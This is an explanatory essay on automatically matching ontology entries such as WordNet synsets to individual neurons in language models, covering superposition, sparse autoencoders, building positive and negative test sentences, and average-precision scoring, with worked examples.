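# Automating the mapping from ontology concepts to individual neurons in a language model

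## What an ontology is, what a neuron is, and what it means to match them

An ontology, in computer science, is a formal list of concepts with stated relations between them, such as "a dog is an animal". A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its layers contain many small numerical units called neurons. Mapping an ontology to a language model means finding the neuron or neurons that represent each concept. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A person can map a few concepts by hand, but ontologies can have a hundred thousand entries or more, so mapping a whole ontology requires a program and a way to check its results.

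### The concepts

The smallest useful ontology has two concepts and one relation, such as "a dog is an animal." This relation lets us infer that whatever is true of all animals is true of dogs. It also makes sentences about dogs a subset of sentences about animals, many of which don't mention dogs.

WordNet, a database of English begun at Princeton in 1985, extends the same relation into long chains. The chain from "dog" runs up through canine, carnivore, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal. Each entry, called a synset, covers one meaning and contains a short definition and the words that share that meaning. The animal sense of "dog" shares a synset with "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris", while the other senses of "dog" have their own synsets. WordNet 3.0 has 117,659 synsets, 82,115 of them for nouns, according to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page. Nearly 16,000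 nouns have more than one sense. The word "dog" alone therefore doesn't determine which synset a program should match to a neuron.

WordNet's creators never called it an ontology, and its hierarchy contains hundreds of inconsistencies. Princeton no longer develops it. The community successor, Open English Wordnet, has about 120,000 synsets, and its latest edition came out on 31 December 2025. That edition moved proper nouns into a separate resource, so whether a mapping includes cities and people can depend on what its makers downloaded.

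Wikidata, the open database that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, is far larger and messier. It had over 120 million entities by 2025, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025). Many of these are individuals, such as Albert Einstein or the planet Earth, whereas the concepts to be mapped are mostly classes. The number of classes is hard to determine. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (2024) counts 17.7 million items that Wikidata marks as instances of "class", more than six million of which are lists, and treats the high total as a sign of errors.

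The hierarchy also differs in shape, because a Wikidata class can have several parents and editors can divide one class in several ways at once. *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2025) gives the example of "animal", which Wikidata divides into sponges and all other animals, vertebrates and invertebrates, and human and non-human animals. Almost any grouping that serves some purpose can become a class, even "former fan of ABBA". A language model is unlikely to have a neuron for each of these classes, so if a program reports one for every entry, its criteria for a match are probably too loose.

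### The neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer adds something to that vector. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on each token by itself. In its simplest form the feed-forward block computes

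$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\, r), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\, h$$

Here $r$ is the residual vector. The matrix $W_{\text{up}}$ expands it into a longer vector, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, the down-projection, shrinks the result back to the original length, and the model adds the output $m$ to the residual stream. Many newer models keep the same layout but multiply in a second vector before the down-projection.

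A neuron is one coordinate of $h$. It has a separate value, called its activation, for each token, so a twelve-token sentence gives twelve activations per neuron. To say whether a neuron is active on a whole sentence, a researcher has to combine these activations, for example by taking the largest.

Studies differ in what they call a neuron. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies the word to any single output dimension of any component. By this definition, BERT base, a small model from 2018, has 768 neurons in one layer's output and another 64 in each attention head. The definition also covers the outputs of projection matrices and the coordinates of the residual stream. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for the entries of a sparse autoencoder,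 which is a separate network from the language model. Neurons have also been called "features", "experts" and "units". It helps to keep "neuron" for a coordinate of $h$ and to use "unit" for whatever a concept is matched to, whether a neuron, a group of neurons or something else.

A mathematical argument favours the narrow sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture sets its coordinate axes apart from all other directions. The residual stream has no such axes. Suppose we multiply whatever the layers add to the stream by an invertible matrix $M$, and multiply whatever they read from it by $M^{-1}$. Ignoring the normalisation steps between blocks, the new model computes exactly what the old one did, but each coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of the old coordinates. The output $m$ is added directly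 to the stream, so its coordinates are just as arbitrary.

The coordinates of $h$ are different, because $\sigma$ acts on them one at a time. Suppose a block has two neurons and the values arriving at them are $(3, -1)$. ReLU turns these into $(3, 0)$. If we instead rotate the pair by a quarter turn before applying ReLU, it becomes $(1, 3)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(3, -1)$. The rotation changes what the block computes, so the rotated axes are not interchangeable with the original ones. This pushes training somewhat toward lining up meaningful properties with single neurons, though Elhage and colleagues caution that training often fails to do so.

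The choice between $h$ and $m$ matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that suffice for a given behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is"). To test a candidate circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. Circuits made of coordinates of $h$ were about a hundred times smaller than those made of coordinates of $m$. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. A program that mistakenly searches the block's outputs, $m$, may therefore miss structure that is plain in $h$, one step earlier.

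### Why they may not line up

A polysemantic neuron responds to several concepts that people regard as unrelated. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It would be hard to find an ontology entry that covers all four. Zhang and colleagues point out that this definition depends on human vocabulary, because the inputs that activate a neuron always form some set, and the neuron looks polysemantic when people have no single name for that set. In this task the vocabulary is the ontology. Suppose a neuron responds to red pencils and red cars. In an ontology that sorts things by function, its inputs fall under two distant entries. Doğan and Patel-Schneider note that Wikidata's design allows for a class "red object", and in an ontology with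 that class the same neuron matches a single entry.

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. It means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. Only $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on five features with only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active,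 a reading along its neighbour's direction gives $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$ instead of zero. A network can tolerate or filter out that error as long as the features rarely occur together. Superposition makes it harder to find a "dog" neuron, because the direction for "dog" may involve many neurons, each of which contributes to many other directions.

I would be wrong to blame superposition for everything, on Bricken and colleagues' evidence.

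Models trained so that superposition could not occur still developed polysemantic neurons, even when only one neuron could be active at a time. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the prediction is perfect a quarter of the time and a three-way guess otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the prediction is always a two-way guess, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

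A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries out of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, an SAE feature, has its own direction $d_i$, and the SAE approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They found the features easier to interpret than the neurons, and a program can score features against an ontology exactly as it would score neurons.

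The approximation loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The paper also reports that usually no small set of SAE features encodes the concept that someone wants. Ordinary neurons have turned out to be better than their reputation. Using a better method for attributing the model's answer to individual units, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for near-perfect results on the verb task, which put neurons level with SAE features. Verb agreement is a narrow piece of grammar, and a small circuit for it does not show that "dog" has a neuron, but the result is a good reason to try neurons before SAEs.

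### From concept to neuron and back

Sajjad and colleagues divide the methods by where they start. Neuron search starts from a concept and ranks neurons by how closely they are associated with it, while concept search starts from a neuron and looks for the concepts it represents. Sharkey and colleagues make much the same distinction between "concept-based interpretability" and "reverse engineering". Neuron search suits an ontology, which already supplies the concepts, but it can't find any that the ontology leaves out. Finding those takes concept search, which requires a further step to match its findings to ontology entries. Early concept search also took a lot of human labour. In a 2017 study described in Sajjad and colleagues' survey, Kádár and colleagues extracted the 20 five-word snippets that most activated each neuron and identified by hand what they had in common.

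The template for this kind of matching came from computer vision. For each unit in a vision network, *Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017) measured the overlap between the image regions that strongly activated the unit and the regions that people had labelled with each concept. It then gave the unit the label with the greatest overlap.

Both searches can work from one table of neurons and concepts, and it is easy to assume that they must then agree. They need not. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of sentences, out of 100 on the topic, on which the neuron is active:

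| | Dog sentences | Cat sentences | Car sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 90 | 10 | 95 |
| Neuron 3 | 40 | 85 | 0 |

In the "dog" column, neuron 2 is active most often, but in neuron 2's row, the best concept is "car". Only neuron 1 has "dog" as its best concept, and the search from "dog" did not select it. Zhang and colleagues treat this mismatch between the two search directions formally. In their example, the concept "tiger" maps to three units, one of which maps back to tigers and cars together.

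Which neuron matches "dog" best also depends on the score. Neuron 1 is active on 65 sentences, 60 of them about dogs, so its precision is 92%. Neuron 2 is active on 195, 90 of them about dogs, so its precision is 46%. A program that ranks by precision picks neuron 1, and one that ranks by the share of dog sentences caught picks neuron 2. (Average precision, a common score, takes both into account.) The result also depends on which sentences are used. Without the car column, neuron 2's precision rises to 90%, and it still catches 90 dog sentences to neuron 1's 60, so it looks like an excellent match for "dog" even though the model hasn't changed.

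### What a match claims

The claim that a neuron stands for "dog" may mean that the neuron is active when a text is about dogs (coverage), that it is active only then (selectivity), or that the model uses it when processing text about dogs (use). These three claims need different evidence.

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A neuron that is active on every English sentence covers "dog" perfectly. So does an ideal neuron for "animal", because every dog is an animal, and only sentences about other animals, such as cats, can distinguish the two concepts. Selectivity isn't enough either, since a neuron that is active only on poodles never fires wrongly for "dog" but misses most dogs. Zhang and colleagues say that a unit "detects" a concept if it is active on essentially all of the concept's examples, and "separates" it if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. The restriction to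 the data matters because neuron 1 in the table, for example, might also respond to Korean text, on which it hasn't been tested.

A neuron could have perfect coverage and selectivity without the model using it. Suppose earlier layers detect that a text is about dogs and a neuron's activation tracks this exactly, but the down-projection writes the result in a direction that no later layer uses. The neuron would pass any test based only on activations, yet removing it would not change the model's output. Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods of this kind find neurons that encode a concept, which does not establish that those neurons matter to the model's performance. To find out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by ablation, which means setting the neuron to zero or to its average value and seeing what the model then fails to do.

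Evidence that the model uses a neuron can also be insufficient. Attribution methods rank neurons by their contribution to a particular prediction, but Sajjad and colleagues note that the ranking doesn't show which concept an important neuron has learned. Bricken and colleagues want a unit's downstream effects to be consistent with a description of the inputs that activate it. If a neuron is active on texts about dogs, and raising its value makes words like "bark" and "leash" more likely, the case for calling it a dog neuron is fairly good. If raising its value mostly makes closing brackets more likely, something is wrong with the label, even if the neuron scored well on the test sentences.

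## Turning ontology entries into test sentences

An ontology entry is a fixed record, but a neuron's activation depends on the text the model is processing, so a program can't compare the two directly. It needs positive sentences, to which the concept applies, and negative sentences, to which it doesn't. It can then check whether the neuron's activation separates the two sets.

A concept's definition is not enough to identify a neuron that responds to that concept. For example, WordNet defines one sense of "poppy" as "annual or biennial or perennial herbs having showy flowers". A neuron that is active on this line could be responding to flowers, to plants in general, to alternatives joined by "or", or to the style of dictionaries. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, use sets of sentences because it is difficult to pin down a concept with only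 one.

Once the program has its sentences, it uses no other information about the target concept. If a rival concept also applies to every positive sentence and to no negative one, no score can distinguish the two, however many sentences there are. So for each rival that matters, the sets need sentences to which only one of the two concepts applies.

### Sentences from a tagged corpus

Suau and colleagues took their sentences from OneSec, a collection in which each sentence has one word tagged with its WordNet sense. For example, the tag dog%1:05:00 marks the animal, while dog%1:18:01 marks a sense that refers to a person. The positive examples for a concept are sentences that contain the word in the chosen sense.

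For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the negative sentences are a random sample of those tagged for other words. For 297 "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences contain the same word in a different sense. These 1,641 concepts, all nouns, make up the SentenceConcepts dataset. Each concept has positive and negative sentences, between 100 and 1,000 of each type, with an average total of about 1,500. A full run therefore puts roughly 2.5 million sentences through the model.

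The choice of negative sentences can greatly change the result. For one sense of "inspiration", the best neuron in GPT-2 large (2019) reached an average precision of 1.0000 when the negatives were unrelated sentences. When the negatives used "inspiration" in another sense, no neuron scored above 0.41. The neuron with the perfect score most likely detects the word in any sense.

The supply of tagged text limits this approach. Suau and colleagues could use only senses with more than 100 sentences in OneSec, and their 1,344 sense concepts amount to less than 2% of WordNet's noun synsets. They also acknowledge that the tags are weak and sometimes inconsistent, so some positive examples probably use the word in the wrong sense.

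### Sentences written by a language model

A language model can write sentences for any entry that has a definition, even if the word is rare. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used two prompts, one for factual sentences and one for very short stories. In each prompt, they gave the model the concept's name, part of speech and WordNet definition, and asked for ten sentences. They also told it to avoid repetition and to use only the concept's name, without mentioning specific types. They tried this with GPT-4, the small open model Mistral-7B-Instruct and an internal chat model.

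They then varied the number of positive and negative sentences to see whether the method kept finding the same expert neurons, meaning neurons whose average precision for a concept exceeds a chosen threshold. They measured the overlap between two sets of experts as

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Repeated runs overlapped by about 0.8. If each run finds 100 neurons, that means about 89 of them are the same.

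Larger negative sets lowered the agreement. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to include sentences that mention the target, such as a sentence written for another concept that also mentions dogs. It may also activate more polysemantic neurons. They settled on 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences per concept, all generated with Mistral. In the 2026 journal version, they still describe the results as stable across models and datasets.

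An overlap of 0.8 suggests that the mapping is fairly stable from one batch of sentences to the next, which automation requires. It doesn't show that the neurons detect the concept, because a method that reliably found detectors of the word "dog" would be just as repeatable. The number of sentences required looks manageable. At 400 positives per synset, covering WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets would take about 33 million sentences, or 3.3 million prompts at ten sentences each, and the positives for one concept can serve as negatives for others.

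### One entry worked through

Suau and colleagues introduce their method with the word "note", which can mean a reminder or a musical tone. Their published list has only one sense of "note", so they never compared the two, but the word is still a good example.

Take the reminder as the target. Suppose that the ontology places it under "document", next to "letter" and "receipt". (WordNet's own arrangement is more elaborate.) These invented sentences could be positives:

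- She left a note on the fridge about the milk.
- He found a note on his monitor with the dentist's number on it.
- Before the trip he scribbled "passport" on a scrap of paper and stuck it to the front door.

The last sentence doesn't contain the word "note", so a neuron that only detects the word will miss it. The negatives have to deal with the other rivals:

| Kind of negative | Example | False match it rules out |
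|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Fog delayed the morning ferry. | A neuron that is active on nearly all English text |
| Same word, other sense | The soprano held the last note for ten seconds. | A neuron for the word "note" |
| Sibling concept | She wrote her landlord a three-page letter about the heating. | A neuron for handwriting or personal messages |
| Parent concept | The archive keeps its documents in acid-free boxes. | A neuron for documents of any kind |

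Every row is needed. A neuron that responds to paper and stationery would pass the same-word test, because the sentences about sopranos don't mention paper, but it would fail the sibling test on the letter to the landlord. A neuron that responds to the word "note" would pass the sibling test, because the letter sentence doesn't contain the word, but it would fail the same-word test.

As with "dog" and "animal", only negative sentences can rule out the parent concept, here "document". A sentence about "the documents on her desk" might well be about notes, so the program needs negatives that clearly concern another kind of document or documents in general. Sentences about entries below the target, such as sticky notes, belong with the positives, just as sentences about poodles do for "dog".

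If the target is the musical tone instead, the first two reminder sentences become same-word negatives. "The pianist played the final chord softly" could be a sibling negative, used to rule out a neuron for music in general. A sentence about a noise in the cellar would work as a negative for the parent, "sound".

The proportions of the different kinds of negatives matter as much as which kinds are included. Suppose that all 400 positives contain the word "note", and that only 10 of the 1,000 negatives do. A neuron that is active exactly when the word appears has a precision of 400/410, or 98%, and looks like an excellent match for the concept. If 400 of the negatives contain the word, its precision falls to 50%. A program can avoid this problem by scoring the neuron separately on each kind of negative and judging it by its worst score, so that a large number of easy negatives can't hide a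 failure on the hard ones.

### Faults in the sentences

A neuron that correctly detects a concept scores lower when the negative sentences also contain that concept. SentenceConcepts includes "person" as a sense concept, and Suau and colleagues excluded only sentences tagged for the word itself when drawing negatives. Sentences tagged for "mother", "doctor" and "pilot" could therefore serve as negatives for "person", although all three are people. A neuron for people would be active on those sentences and score badly, while a detector of the word "person" would score well. The best neuron in GPT-2 large reached 0.975 on this test, which looks more like evidence of a word detector than of a neuron for people.

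The program can partly fix this by following the ontology's links down from the target and removing every sentence tagged for an entry below it. But a tag covers only one word, and a sentence tagged for "elevator" may well mention someone riding in one. The program therefore has to check the whole sentence, for instance by asking a language model whether the concept applies. Even a few missed sentences lower the measured precision. If 20 of 1,000 negatives contain the concept, a perfect neuron that is active on all of them has a precision of only 400/420, or 95%. Clean negatives will be hard to find for a concept as broad as "person".

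The generated sentences also contain keyword giveaways. The instruction to use only the concept's name and no specific types puts the same word in nearly every positive. It also keeps sentences about poodles out of the positives for "dog", so the test can't show whether a neuron covers different kinds of dog. The instruction presumably keeps the sentences on topic, but a second batch that describes the concept without naming it would make the test much harder to pass by accident.

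Generated text can also be too uniform. One published sample for "poppy", written by Mistral and listed under the story prompt, only rewords the dictionary definition. Others involve gardeners, a farmer's crops and a hillside in spring. A neuron for gardening might be active on most of these, and only negative examples about tulips or tomatoes would show that it isn't specific to poppies. When a chatbot writes the positive examples and the negative ones come from the web, a neuron that responds to chatbot prose can look like a neuron for any concept. Fedzechkina and colleagues avoided this by having the same model write both sets.

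A difference in length between the positive and negative sentences is easier to miss. Suau and colleagues represent each sentence by the neuron's highest activation on any of its tokens, so longer sentences have more chances to produce a high value. If the positives are two-line stories and the negatives are short facts, many irrelevant neurons will look mildly associated with the concept. Sentences in the two sets should therefore be similar in length.

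### Matches that hold on only one corpus

Clean, varied sentences can still come from too narrow a range of text. In the classic demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT base and looked at the ten that most activated a given neuron. (Here a "neuron" is a coordinate of the last layer's output, read at a marker token that stands for the whole text.) Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from online novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

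Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons at random and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were a neuron's top sentences and which were random controls. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and only 14% of the random ones, so the patterns were real. But they changed between corpora, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four tested.

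Their explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of activation space. A simple linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy. The Quora sentences furthest along a given direction therefore differ from the Wikipedia sentences furthest along it. Sentences close together in this space tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten from any region will usually have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the question-answering passages.

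An ontology-based program works in the other direction, from concept to neuron, but it can make the same error. If the positive sentences are about song meanings, the negatives are about other things, and all of them come from Quora, neuron 221 might look like a good match for "song". The same test on Wikipedia text might find no connection. Mixing corpora carelessly is worse. If the positives come from novels and the negatives from Wikipedia, a neuron that only distinguishes fiction from encyclopedias will pass the test.

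The problem may be less severe for neurons inside the feed-forward block, which has a privileged basis. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead studied a layer's output, where randomly chosen directions showed patterns in 82% of cases, about as often as BERT's neurons did. This is expected, because a layer's output has no privileged basis.

Later work suggests that the dependence on test data extends beyond BERT. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* found that recognition of concepts such as control of the centre dropped by 10–20% in a grandmaster-level chess transformer when games began from randomised positions. Researchers also use positive and negative texts to compute steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect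 of these vectors varies substantially with the dataset and the prompt template.

The stability that Fedzechkina and colleagues report is more encouraging but not conclusive, because two sets of sentences that come from the same prompts and definition are much more alike than Quora posts and a novel. The BERT study's advice to test every hypothesis on several datasets still seems right. For an ontology, this means collecting positive and negative examples within each of several corpora, such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and generated text, and accepting a neuron only if it separates them in every corpus.

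### WordNet as a yardstick

Even with perfect sentences, the program tests whether a model's categories match those of WordNet's editors, whose hierarchy is often unintuitive. For example, "animal" is seven steps above "dog" on the path through "canine" and "carnivore", though most people would put it directly above. WordNet also gives "dog" a second parent, "domestic animal". The program gets wolves and foxes if it takes its sibling negatives from under "canine", but livestock if it takes them from under "domestic animal". Wolves make for a much harder test, so the same neuron could pass or fail depending on which parent the program uses.

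Fedzechkina and colleagues studied hierarchies using their own list of ten everyday categories with four members each. Under "animal" they put cat, dog, cheetah and horse. This avoids the odd intermediate levels, but someone has to write the list, and forty members cover far less than a whole ontology.

Some WordNet senses are also so close that ordinary sentences don't distinguish them. For example, "country" can mean a territory or the people organised under its government, and "She moved to another country" fits both senses. Suau and colleagues included this pair among their homograph concepts, along with two senses of "market", the world of commerce and the customers for a product. Single neurons did poorly on both pairs. This might be due to a limitation of the models, but it might equally be because the senses differ little or the tags are unreliable.

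Human readers can help separate these explanations. If readers given both definitions can't sort the sentences either, a failed match is not evidence about the model, and the program should merge the two entries or leave them out.

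## Scoring every neuron against every concept

Once a program has labelled sentences for a concept, it can test every neuron in the model against them. Suau and colleagues treat each neuron as a ready-made classifier, where a high activation counts as a prediction that the concept is present. They score these predictions against the labels using average precision (AP), as do several studies from 2025 and 2026.

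### The procedure

For one concept, the steps are:

1. Run each positive and negative sentence through the model once and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. Keep only each neuron's highest activation in each sentence, so that it has one number per sentence.
3. For each neuron, sort the sentences from the highest number to the lowest.
4. Compute the AP from the positions of the positive sentences.
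5. Keep the neurons with the best AP, or all those above a threshold.

Suppose the concept is "dog" and three of eight sentences are about dogs. One invented neuron sorts them like this:

| Rank | Highest activation | About dogs? | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | yes | 2/2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | no | |
| 4 | 1.9 | yes | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | no | |
| 6 | 0.3 | no | |
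| 7 | 0.1 | no | |
| 8 | 0.0 | no | |

The precision at a rank is the share of sentences down to that point that are positive. AP is the average of the precisions at the ranks where a positive appears. If there are $P$ positives and the $k$-th of them is at rank $r_k$, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.917$$

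A neuron that ranks every positive above every negative scores 1. Mistakes near the top of the ranking lower the score the most. If the stray sentence had come first, with the dog sentences at ranks 2, 3 and 4, the AP would have been 0.639.

A neuron that ranks the sentences at random gets an AP roughly equal to the share of positives, so the same AP can mean different things for different concepts. Suau and colleagues allowed 100 to 1,000 sentences of each type. A random ranking scores about 0.09 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, but about 0.91 with 1,000 positives and 100 negatives, where an AP of 0.95 would be only slightly better than chance. Fedzechkina and colleagues use 400 positives and 1,000 negatives for every concept, so the chance level is always about 0.29.

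Which number to record in step 1 is less obvious in newer models. The feed-forward block of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, computes two vectors, applies a nonlinearity to one and multiplies the two entry by entry. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) recorded the vector without the nonlinearity, because it had looked more promising in an earlier comparison. The product can be strongly negative, and step 2 discards such values. A program can catch neurons that mark a concept with strongly negative values by scoring each neuron a second time with the sign of its values flipped.

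### The cost

Suau and colleagues scored 414,720 units in GPT-2 large, 11,520 in each of its 36 layers. Of these, 184,320 are neurons in the narrow sense, meaning units in the expanded vector of the feed-forward block. The rest are outputs of the attention block and of the projections back to the residual stream. Scoring each unit against 1,641 concepts gives about 681 million AP scores, which fit into 2.5 GB.

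All of these scores come from one set of forward passes, the step that takes the most computation. For BERT base, Suau and colleagues estimate that these passes take about six hours on one GPU, or 45 minutes on eight. Evaluating a model on the usual language benchmarks took more computation, because each benchmark required further training.

The method scales reasonably well to a whole ontology, so computing power is not the main obstacle to automating the search. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons, or 458,752 in total. Scoring them against WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets would produce about 38 billion numbers, or 150 GB, and a program that keeps only the best hundred neurons per concept can discard nearly all of them. The activations for 33 million positive sentences would take up far more space, about 30 TB even at two bytes each. But the activations for one concept's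 1,400 sentences take up only 1.3 GB, so the program can process one concept at a time and delete the activations as it goes.

### What the search found in older models

Suau and colleagues say that a model has acquired a concept if at least one unit reaches a threshold AP. They set the threshold at 0.997 for sense concepts and at 0.985 for homograph concepts, whose negatives use the same word in another sense. These are some of their results for models from 2018 to 2019:

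| Model | Parameters | Sense concepts acquired (of 1,344) | Homograph concepts acquired (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 110M | 1.04% | 5.72% |
| BERT large | 330M | 7.51% | 5.72% |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 1.79% | 1.35% |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 15.03% | 3.37% |
| RoBERTa large | 355M | 14.66% | 5.05% |
| XLM | 667M | 9.30% | 5.39% |

The low percentages mostly reflect the extreme thresholds. Suau and colleagues chose the thresholds that made the share of acquired concepts correlate best with the models' benchmark results. The correlation was strong ($r^2 = 0.833$) but was based on five models at most, so it doesn't establish 0.997 as the point where a neuron starts to represent a concept. In RoBERTa large, almost every sense concept had a unit with an AP above 0.90. At a threshold of 0.95, the median sense concept had 7 expert units out of 221,184, and most concepts had fewer than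 50.

The homograph results are much weaker. No model acquired more than 17 of the 297 homograph concepts, despite the lower threshold, and in RoBERTa large the best AP for a homograph concept varied across almost the whole range. Many of the sense experts are probably just word detectors, because a neuron that detects the word regardless of its meaning passes the sense test but fails the homograph test.

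The layers where these concepts were found support this. Shallow layers, which are closer to the input words, acquired more sense concepts than deep ones, especially in GPT-2 large. Homograph concepts were spread across the layers, with few in the first blocks. Distinguishing a musical "note" from a "note" left as a reminder requires context, and the early layers have incorporated little of it.

Feed-forward neurons also did better than the other units. In GPT-2 large, the expanded feed-forward layer acquired about 3.5 times as many concepts as the corresponding attention layer and over ten times as many as either projection layer. Having more units explains only some of that lead, since the feed-forward layer has just a third more units than the attention layer and four times as many as a projection layer. One would expect this advantage if the privileged basis pushes concepts toward single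 neurons.

### The same score in 2025 and 2026

Fedzechkina and colleagues applied AP to three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The larger models had more expert neurons per concept, even as a share of all their neurons, and the difference grew as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of feed-forward experts generally increased with depth. At 0.9, more of the experts were in earlier layers, as in the 2020 study. Nearly all of the positive sentences contain the concept's name, so a neuron that detects the name could easily score above 0.9. A program that keeps only the top scorer for each concept may therefore select neurons that detect the name and miss deeper neurons that respond to the meaning but score lower.

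Translation offers a way to separate the two, because a neuron that scores well for both "house" and "casa" can't be detecting just one spelling. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) took English sentences for 200 WordNet senses and used a model to translate them into other languages. They then computed the AP of every feed-forward neuron in each language, at several checkpoints of the multilingual model BLOOM. Early in training, a neuron's AP for a concept in one language was only a fairly weak predictor of its AP in another. By step 400,000, the scores agreed much more closely.

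Shared vocabulary still explains part of the agreement, which was higher among languages written in the Latin alphabet. But agreement was also high among four Dravidian languages, including Tamil and Telugu, despite their different scripts. An ontology program could use translated sentences as an extra test, although translation errors would add sentences with the wrong sense to the positive examples.

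*Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) uses the same search but treats a whole language as the concept and changes the score to AUROC, the probability that a random positive sentence gets a higher activation than a random negative one. In the dog example, the neuron orders 14 of the 15 positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.933. Chance is 0.5 whatever the share of positives, so AUROC is easier than AP to compare across concepts. It also penalizes mistakes among the highest activations less than AP does.

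In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the Big Five, a set of five broad personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. They used the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire as their sentences, 12 for each trait. In Llama 3 8B, the thousand most selective neurons for each trait clustered around layers 6–11 and 16–19.

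Harada and Hamada recorded each neuron's activation at the final token, after instructing the model to answer with one of the five trait names, rather than taking its highest activation in the sentence. A neuron could score well there because it responds to a description of an extravert, or because it helps produce the answer "Extraversion". Only the first kind of neuron would match the concept in ordinary text.

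They also selected neurons by rank, without a minimum AP. For their later experiments they took the top 30%, which would be about 138,000 neurons across the whole model. Always taking the top 30% selects the same number of neurons for every concept, including one the model has never learned.

The finding that different traits have largely separate neurons also needs a better baseline. The top 10% of units for two traits overlapped far less than random selections would. But the positive examples for one trait are the negative examples for the others, and only one statement can come first in a neuron's ranking. Even noise would therefore produce less overlap than random selection. Shuffling the trait labels and repeating the search would show how much of the separation is real.

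### Matches by chance

When there are only a few sentences, testing hundreds of thousands of neurons is certain to turn up some lucky ones. Three positives among eight sentences can occupy

$$\binom{8}{3} = 56$$

different sets of ranks, and only one of these gives an AP of 1. A neuron that sorts the sentences at random gets a perfect score once in 56 tries. GPT-2 large would therefore have about 414,720/56 ≈ 7,400 perfect "dog" neurons even if none of its units had anything to do with dogs.

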